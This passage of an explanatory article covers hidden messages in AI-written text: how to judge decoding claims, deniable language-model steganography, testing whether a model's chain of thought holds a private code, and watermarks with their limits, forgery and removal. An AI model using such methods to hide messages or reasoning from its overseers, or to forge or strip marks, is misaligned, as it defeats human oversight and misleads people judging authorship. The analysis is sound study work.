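Decoding rules chosen after seeing the text also count as attempts, though they are harder to count than keys. Suppose someone reports that a chatbot has spelled out "HELP". The letters might have come from the beginnings or ends of its words, sentences, lines or paragraphs, read forwards from the start or backwards from the end. That makes 16 rules, or 416 if the finder may also shift every letter along the alphabet by the same amount. A person who searches 10,000 answers this way makes about 4.2 million attempts. Four random letters spell "HELP" once in about 457,000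 attempts, so the search should find it about nine times in text that contains no message, and find "FREE", "OBEY" and "KILL" about as often.

A small change in the decoding rule can destroy the evidence for a hidden message. Scholars know who wrote *Contramours*, a sixteenth-century dialogue on love, because the first letters of the 14 lines in one of its opening poems spell "Thomas Sebillet". Shapiro supposes that the name could have been in any of five poems, at the beginnings or ends of the lines, which leaves only ten places to look. But if the decoder could choose any of the first ten letters on each line, there would be 10¹⁴ possible readings. That choice amounts to about 47 bits, roughly equal to the 45 to 49 bits of redundancy in 14 letters of ordinary language, so a readable message could appear by chance.

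Claims about a private vocabulary give the interpreter even more freedom. Someone reading a model's odd chain of thought might decide that "marinade" means "password" and "overcast" means "the user is watching". Láng warns that if a decoder may assign a noun to every symbol, the same text can become a prayer, a list of demons or a string of profanities. A long enough text can still provide a test, because meanings worked out from one part should also make sense of the rest. Two Hungarian researchers, Gábor Tokai and Levente Király, gained support this way for their reading of the Rohonc Codex, a manuscript in an unknown script. Their dictionary produced familiar Gospel details elsewhere in the book, including five loaves and two fish.

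### When wrong keys also produce fluent text

Shannon's formula works because a wrong key normally produces gibberish, but with a language model, a wrong key can produce fluent text. Suppose a sender uses a model to compress a message into bits before hiding it. The receiver's software uses the model to turn the bits back into words, assigning more bit patterns to likelier words. A wrong key gives the software random bits, and choosing words with random bits is the same as sampling from the model, so the output is fluent even though nobody wrote it. With ideal compression, R is zero and the unicity distance is infinite, so fluency can't show that the key is right, however long the message is.

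Text decoded with Calgacus has a similar weakness as evidence of a hidden message, because the receiver's model generates that text by following a list of ranks. The wrong prompt gives the wrong ranks, but if they are mostly low, the model will still write something plausible. Norelli and Bronstein note that an attacker who finds the right prompt may therefore be unable to tell that it is right. The true message is usually more probable than its cover texts, which is a useful clue, but for some prompts the difference nearly disappears.

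The sender can use this uncertainty to deny the true message. If the police demand the key, the sender can hand over a different prompt that turns the same cover text into something harmless. Cryptographers call this deniability. The simplest example, much older than language models, is a cipher that shifts each letter by its own random amount, with a key that lists all the shifts. If the real key turns the scrambled text into "ATTACK", the sender can work out in a minute another key that turns it into "PICNIC".

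Deniability protects a dissident from the secret police, but it also lets a false accuser invent a message and produce a key that seems to confirm it. An investigator who is shown a key and a fluent message should therefore ask when the key was chosen and who controlled it.

A sender who wants the message to be provable can add back some redundancy, for example with a 64-bit check number calculated from the message and the key. A wrong key would then pass the check only about once in 18 billion billion attempts. But the check number also makes a false key much harder to find, so the sender loses most of the deniability.

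### A protocol for judging a claim

Someone who announces a secret message in a machine-written text should be able to meet four conditions:

1. **Fix the rule and the key in advance.** The claimant writes down exactly how to decode the text, including how to treat punctuation, spelling and unclear cases, before seeing the text to be tested. To keep the key secret for the time being, the claimant can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that another key would almost certainly not match.
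2. **Test control texts.** The claimant applies the same rule to similar texts that can't contain the message, and tries wrong keys on the suspect text. R. H. Winnick, a literary scholar, found three lines in Shakespeare's sonnets that each contained every letter needed to spell "Wriothesley", an earl's name, twice. Other poets' sonnets had such lines about as often, as Shapiro notes, which should have ended the matter, but Winnick defended the claim on literary grounds.
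3. **Count every attempt.** The total includes failed keys, abandoned rules, texts in which nothing turned up, and other messages that the claimant would have accepted. If the claimant can't reconstruct the total, the original discovery is only a reason to run a new test.
4. **Predict a message in new text.** If a company says it can hide messages in its chatbot's answers, a tester can choose 20 random bits, have the company hide them, and give the finished text to a separate decoder who has the key but hasn't seen the bits. Guessing would get all 20 right about once in a million tries. If the claim is that a model has its own private code, the decoder can use it to predict something that the visible text doesn't reveal, such as which of two files an AI agent will open next. Another reader, without the code, should make the same predictions from the same text, in case the visible wording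 gives the answer away.

Shapiro treats a claim that fails these tests as uncertain, because a genuine message can be too short to confirm and historical evidence can support a reading that the mathematics can't. But if the claimant could choose the rule freely after seeing the text, Shapiro would treat failure as a refutation.

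## What does a hidden mark prove about who wrote a text?

A watermark is evidence that a particular company's AI system processed a text. If the text is long and the mark is strong, the watermark is also evidence that the system chose much of the wording. It can't show who supplied the ideas or who is responsible for the result. Outsiders have to trust the company, because it usually holds the only key.

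### Processing, wording, ideas and responsibility

When people say that an AI wrote a press release, they may mean that an AI system processed it, chose its wording, or came up with its content. They may also be accusing a particular employee of passing off a machine's work as their own. One of these claims can be true when the others are false. Suppose a press officer writes a release in Spanish and has Claude translate it. Claude chose every word of the English version, so the watermark will be about as strong as if Claude had invented the story from a one-line prompt. But the officer supplied the facts and argument, and the employer is responsible for publishing them. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned communications teams that they could put an AI signature on their own drafts this way.

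Proofreading leaves much less evidence. Suppose Claude makes 40 corrections to a 1,000-token essay, each a choice between two equally likely words. Under Aaronson's rule, the corrections raise the expected score from 1,000 to 1,020. The standard deviation is about 32, so a detector would usually miss them. If Claude instead rewrites half the essay, with the same kind of choice at each token, the expected score rises by 250, or nearly eight standard deviations. A few dozen corrections couldn't plausibly produce a score that high, so it would be good evidence that Claude composed a substantial part of the wording.

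Even with a very high score, a reader can't tell whether an AI drafted a text or rewrote someone else's. Anthropic says that its watermark doesn't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". A better detector wouldn't help, because in both cases the same software picked the words with the same key. If a person and an AI each wrote part of a draft, a detector that searches for high-scoring stretches may find the mark in only one of four paragraphs. An editor then knows which paragraph to ask about, though that paragraph could be either a routine summary of earlier work or the central argument.

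Earp (2026), in *Watermarks are not the solution*, questions what even perfect detection would establish in academic publishing, since AI-influenced wording may correlate poorly with human intellectual contribution. Suppose one student gets a thesis and an outline from Claude but writes every sentence by hand, which leaves no watermark. Another spends a month on an original argument and then asks Claude to rewrite it in fluent English, which leaves a strong one. A teacher who relied on the watermark to judge who had done the thinking would be wrong about both students. But some questions are about wording, and an examiner in a test of written English would learn something useful from the second student's watermark.

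The mark also can't show who gave Claude the text. A co-author, translator or journal editor might have done so after the named author finished. Anthropic says the watermark doesn't change who owns a text or who is legally responsible for it.

### When the detector finds nothing

A text without a detectable mark may still be entirely machine-written. The writer may have used another company's chatbot, an open model with no watermark, or a Claude model before Anthropic began marking its text. The passage may also be too short for a mark to be detected, or someone may have reworded it. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that a tool for removing Claude's watermark collected more than 10,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the programming site GitHub within a week of Anthropic's announcement, although nobody had published any evidence that it worked.

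If a detector misses 20% of the unedited passages from a company's model and clears 99% of passages without the mark, a negative result cuts the odds that a passage is unedited text from that model to about a fifth of what they were. It does nothing to rule out other kinds of machine writing. People who want to hide their use of AI are also the most likely to reword the text or choose an unmarked model, so a negative result is least informative about them.

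### How often a flag is right

A detector's false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that it flags. A teacher with a flagged essay instead needs to know what share of flagged essays carry the mark, which depends on how common marked essays are.

Suppose a school tests 1,000 essays with a detector that finds 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, as OpenAI's roughly does on 200-token psychology passages. If 100 of the essays carry the mark, the detector finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900. About 90% of its flags are right. If only 10 essays carry the mark, the detector finds 8 and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 990, so fewer than half of its flags are right. In general, if π is the share of texts that carry the mark, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

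πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

| Marked texts in 1,000 | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 1% | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 80% | 1% | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| 100, then edited | 17% | 1% | 17 | 9 | 65% |
| 10, then edited | 17% | 1% | 2 | 10 | 15% |
| 10 | 30% | 0.01% | 3 | 0.1 | 97% |

The rows for edited texts use the detection rate that Rijo reports for texts with a quarter of their words changed. Editing makes a flag less trustworthy because the detector finds fewer marked texts but wrongly flags as many unmarked ones as before. The last row shows the much stricter threshold that a shared service with a hundred detectors would need. At that threshold, the detector would miss seven of the ten marked essays, but nearly all of its flags would be correct.

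A school that plans to punish students should prefer the stricter threshold, and even then a correct flag isn't proof of cheating. Suppose half of the 100 marked essays came from students who used Claude in ways the school allows, such as polishing their English. Then only about 40 of the 89 students with flagged essays broke the rules. In *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, Goldbach (2026), who used to build plagiarism-detection tools, warns that a university can lose in court when it defends an accusation based on a detector's number. The warning is about detectors that judge style, but a watermark detector has the same disadvantage at a hearing, because a student can't examine a secret key the way they can compare a copied paragraph with its source.

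Employers may see so many marked texts that nearly every flag is correct. But a manager learns very little from a flag on a report in an office where most people use Claude. A flag matters more when someone has paid for the wording itself. If a client pays an agency for human translation and the text carries a strong mark, the client has good reason to ask for an explanation.

Courts usually have other evidence, which sets the starting odds. A flag from the detector in the first row multiplies those odds by 80, the ratio of its detection rate to its false positive rate. If the other evidence puts the odds at four to one against the text being marked, the flag changes them to 20 to one in favor. But if investigators found the suspect by running the detector on thousands of essays, the starting odds are those for any essay in that set, and the flag may be more likely wrong than right. A judge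 should also ask for the score, because a text that barely crosses the 1% threshold gets the same flag as one whose score would arise by chance once in three billion texts.

### The company as its own witness

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, imagine a company taken to court over a text its model allegedly wrote. If only the company can run the detector, the court must rely on the accused to report whether the text carries the mark. A company could also benefit from a positive result, for example when it sues a competitor for training on its output. Nemecek and colleagues add that the company sets the detector's threshold, decides who may use it and settles disputes about it. Someone whose text is wrongly flagged can challenge the result only with the company's own tools.

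Nemecek and colleagues sort the assurances that Anthropic gave in August 2026 by what it would take to check them. Outsiders can test only one of the five on Claude itself:

| Anthropic's assurance | Who can test it on Claude | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Readers can't notice the watermark | Outsiders, if Anthropic cooperates | Blind comparisons of marked and unmarked answers |
| It has no practical effect on quality or content | Outsiders, if Anthropic cooperates | Matched answers with the watermark on and off |
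| It adds no hidden characters or extra tokens | Anyone | Inspecting the characters and counting the tokens |
| It survives light editing, but not a complete rewrite | Outsiders, if Anthropic cooperates | Standard editing tests on a detector that reports scores |
| It contains no identifying information | Nobody outside the company at present | An independent audit of the keys |

The assurance about hidden characters has held up so far. Nemecek and colleagues could test how the general method affects quality, but not how Anthropic's version does. They ran the public SynthID-Text code on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 prompts, they generated a marked answer, an unmarked answer from the same seed, and another unmarked answer from a different seed to measure how much two ordinary answers differ. The watermark changed the text's average perplexity, a measure of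 how poorly a language model predicts it, by 0.3%. On Llama, changing the seed alone changed it by 1.5%. A judge model showed almost no preference between marked and unmarked answers.

They also had the models solve 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each. On Gemma, the watermark made no measurable difference to the share of programs that passed their tests. On Llama, the share fell from 63.8% to 60.7%. The drop is a little surprising because the method should preserve every token's probability. It may have occurred because that guarantee holds on average over all keys, so a single key can lower the score on a given set of problems by chance. Repeating the test with many keys would show whether this explains the drop.

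Detection was much weaker than in OpenAI's tests of textGrain. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found 39% of the marked prose passages at 200 tokens and between 56% and 59% at 400. It did barely better than chance on code. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector that gives every round of the tournament equal weight, so a company's own detector may do better. If a school used this simple detector on 1,000 essays of 200 tokens, and 10 of them carried the mark, fewer than three in ten of the essays it flagged would be marked.

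The paper makes five proposals. Companies should release matched answers with the watermark on and off, along with a detector that reports scores. They should disclose their settings, including whether the software turns off the watermark where the text is too predictable. Independent auditors should examine how companies manage their keys and detectors, and people should be able to dispute a result without relying only on the company. Researchers need a common test protocol, with separate results for each language and type of content. Finally, all companies should let people check a text through the same kind of interface.

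A company could carry out the first two proposals by itself, and producing the matched answers would cost it little. It has more reason to hesitate over sharing scores, because anyone who can see a text's score can keep editing the text until the score drops. Nemecek and colleagues suggest showing scores only to accredited organizations as one way to address this. The other three proposals need institutions that don't yet exist.

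### Could a watermark identify the user?

Anthropic says nobody could learn anything about a user, their employer or their conversations from its watermark or the key. Google's published description of SynthID-Text includes no payload. OpenAI makes a narrower claim. It says its detector doesn't identify the user, which leaves open whether the text itself contains identifying information.

Twenty bits are enough to give each of a million customers a different number, and a 200-token answer from Llama 3 has room for about 135 hidden bits. With an undetectable payload scheme such as Zamir's, someone without the key can't practically tell whether a text contains a customer number. Even someone who holds the key to an announced watermark can't rule out a payload hidden under a second key.

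A company could also trace users without a payload by giving each customer a separate key and checking which one matches a text. With a million keys, each key's false positive rate would have to be about one in 100 million to keep the overall rate at 1%. If scores follow a bell curve, OpenAI's psychology passages would have to be about 830 tokens long, instead of 200, to catch 80% of them at that rate. This method could work for a long essay but would usually fail for a short email.

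It seems that an outside test could distinguish separate keys from a shared one in a watermark like Claude's, though Nemecek and colleagues argue that no such test can. Desyatirikov found what looked like one key's pattern of fruit preferences in two Claude models. Two customers could run the same test from different accounts and compare their patterns. A clear difference would suggest separate keys. Matching patterns would suggest that the accounts aren't being traced in this simple way, but they wouldn't rule out an undetectable payload.

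An auditor with access to the company's systems could find out much more by counting the keys, seeing who can use them, and reading the sampling software to check whether an account number enters the calculation. If it doesn't, running the same prompt with the same random numbers under two accounts should give identical answers. To check that the public service runs the software under review, the auditor could pick real answers at random and ask the company to reproduce them from its records. The audit would cover only the systems and dates examined, so it would need repeating.

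Even without a watermark, a company may be able to identify a user by searching its stored conversations for the text. Writing style can also identify a writer. The journalist Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus could name her from 125 words of unpublished work, according to SFist (2026). A friend repeated the test on another computer and got the same result, and Claude also recognized Piper's fiction, a film review and a college application essay. Most people would be harder to recognize because they have published much less than Piper.

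### Forged marks

A genuine watermark can end up on words that the company's model never wrote. Suppose someone takes a marked passage of 200 even choices and adds the word "not" to its main sentence. With a four-token window, this spoils the numbers of the next four tokens, so the surplus in the score falls from 100 to about 98. The detector will still find overwhelming evidence of a watermark, even though the passage now means the opposite. Researchers call this a piggyback attack. In an example from *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), reversing the sentiment of a marked text lowered the detector's confidence only from 0.95 to 0.85.

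This weakness is hard to avoid because companies want their marks to survive light edits, such as one added word. *DualGuard* (2025) describes a watermark designed to detect such changes and trace where they came from.

Forgers can also put a mark on text that never went through the model. Earp notes that researchers have learned enough about some watermarks, by querying a model repeatedly, to make other text appear marked. Forgery is much easier for someone with the key, since an ordinary watermark uses the same key for marking and detection. An expert witness who was given a company's key to check a disputed text could also use it to produce new marked text. A positive result therefore doesn't by itself show that the company's model produced the text in its present form.

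### A watermark that anyone can check

Fairoze and colleagues avoid sharing a secret key by hiding a digital signature in the text. Signing the text requires a private key, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

The software first lets the model write an opening normally. It hashes the opening, signs the hash with the private key and adds extra bits for error correction. It then uses a second hash of the opening to scramble the result into random-looking bits. To write each of these bits into the text, the software samples a block of tokens and hashes the block to a 0 or 1. If the result doesn't match the bit it needs, it discards the block and samples another. About half of all blocks match, so each bit takes two attempts on average. A checker repeats the hashes, recovers the signature and verifies it with the public key.

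Predictable text can leave the software with no block that gives the right bit. After "Tyrannosaurus" the next word is almost certainly "Rex", and if that gives the wrong bit, trying again won't help. The software then accepts the wrong bit, and the checker later repairs it using error correction, which can correct a limited number of such blocks.

With this method, a court wouldn't have to rely on the company's detector, and a patient could check a summary of their medical records without sending it to anyone. False positives should almost never occur, so a flag could be trusted even if only one text in a million carried the mark. A forger would have to copy a long run of tokens from a genuine marked text.

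The main drawbacks are that the text must be long and the mark is fragile. If a signature had 300 bits and each took a block of ten tokens, the mark would need 3,000 tokens, or about 2,250 words, before any error correction. Changing a single token in the opening changes its hash and breaks the signature. Adding a word after the opening shifts all the following blocks. The scheme by Fairoze and colleagues guarantees detection only if a long enough run of tokens survives unchanged. Anyone trying to remove the mark can also use the public key to check whether they have succeeded.

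Fairoze and colleagues hope that a company could also point to a missing signature to show that it didn't generate a text. That would work only for text that nobody could have edited. A signature that anyone can check could still hide a customer number. Simmons showed decades ago that digital signatures can carry secret bits, and the company could hide more in its choice among suitable blocks.

### Style detectors, logs and signed notes

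Stylistic detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram look for phrasing typical of AI. They need no key, so they can test text from any model. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested both on 642 abstracts of academic papers. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT existed, although with so few texts the true false positive rate could still be about 1%.

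Karr and colleagues then had a Gemini model rewrite the older abstracts to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten versions and GPTZero 38%. When Gemini wrote new abstracts from the papers, the figures were 97% and 84%. The detectors evidently respond to AI wording, but a flag from them, like a watermark, can mean that the AI either drafted the text or rewrote it. After the AI versions went through a "humanizer", a program that rewords text to avoid detection, neither detector flagged more than about 4% of them.

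Karr and colleagues conclude that an honest student who uses AI for editing runs a greater risk than a cheat who uses a humanizer. Their evidence about the cheat is strong, at least for the one humanizer they tested, but their evidence about the student is weaker. They asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar, so the results don't show how often ordinary proofreading would trigger a flag.

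A writer's style can also cause false alarms. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared detectors on 135,389 pairs of texts, each an original and its professionally edited version. Detectors had widely different false positive rates on the same human writing, and editing raised scores on some detectors and lowered them on others. Goldbach cites a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers, but that test dates from 2023. Nemecek and colleagues point out that such results don't carry over directly to watermarks, because a watermark detector looks for the effect of a key, not for a style. Someone who writes simple English without AI has no special reason to worry about a watermark detector. Non-native speakers may still be correctly flagged more often if they use AI more often to polish their writing.

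A company's server logs can be much better evidence than a watermark or a style. Adobe's Experience League site contrasts detection, which tries to reconstruct a text's past, with records made while someone is working on it. A stored conversation shows whether a user pasted in a finished essay for correction or typed "write me an essay on the causes of the First World War", so it can show who supplied the wording and many of the ideas. It also links the text to an account, though someone else may have been using it. But the company again controls the evidence and may have deleted it, and searching private conversations is a serious intrusion. If the user ran an open model at home, there will be no log.

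Signed metadata is a cryptographic note that a company attaches to a file. It is hard to forge and can record who signed the file and how it was created or edited. OpenAI warns that the note can disappear when someone takes a screenshot, changes the file's format or uploads it to another site. Anthropic says its notes show only that Claude processed a file, so they support the same limited claim as its watermark.

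Karr and colleagues recommend that schools look at drafts, revision histories and the student's explanation of the work. Goldbach likewise wants universities to assess how students develop and defend their ideas. A student who can answer detailed questions about an essay probably understands it, even if the argument first came from a chatbot.
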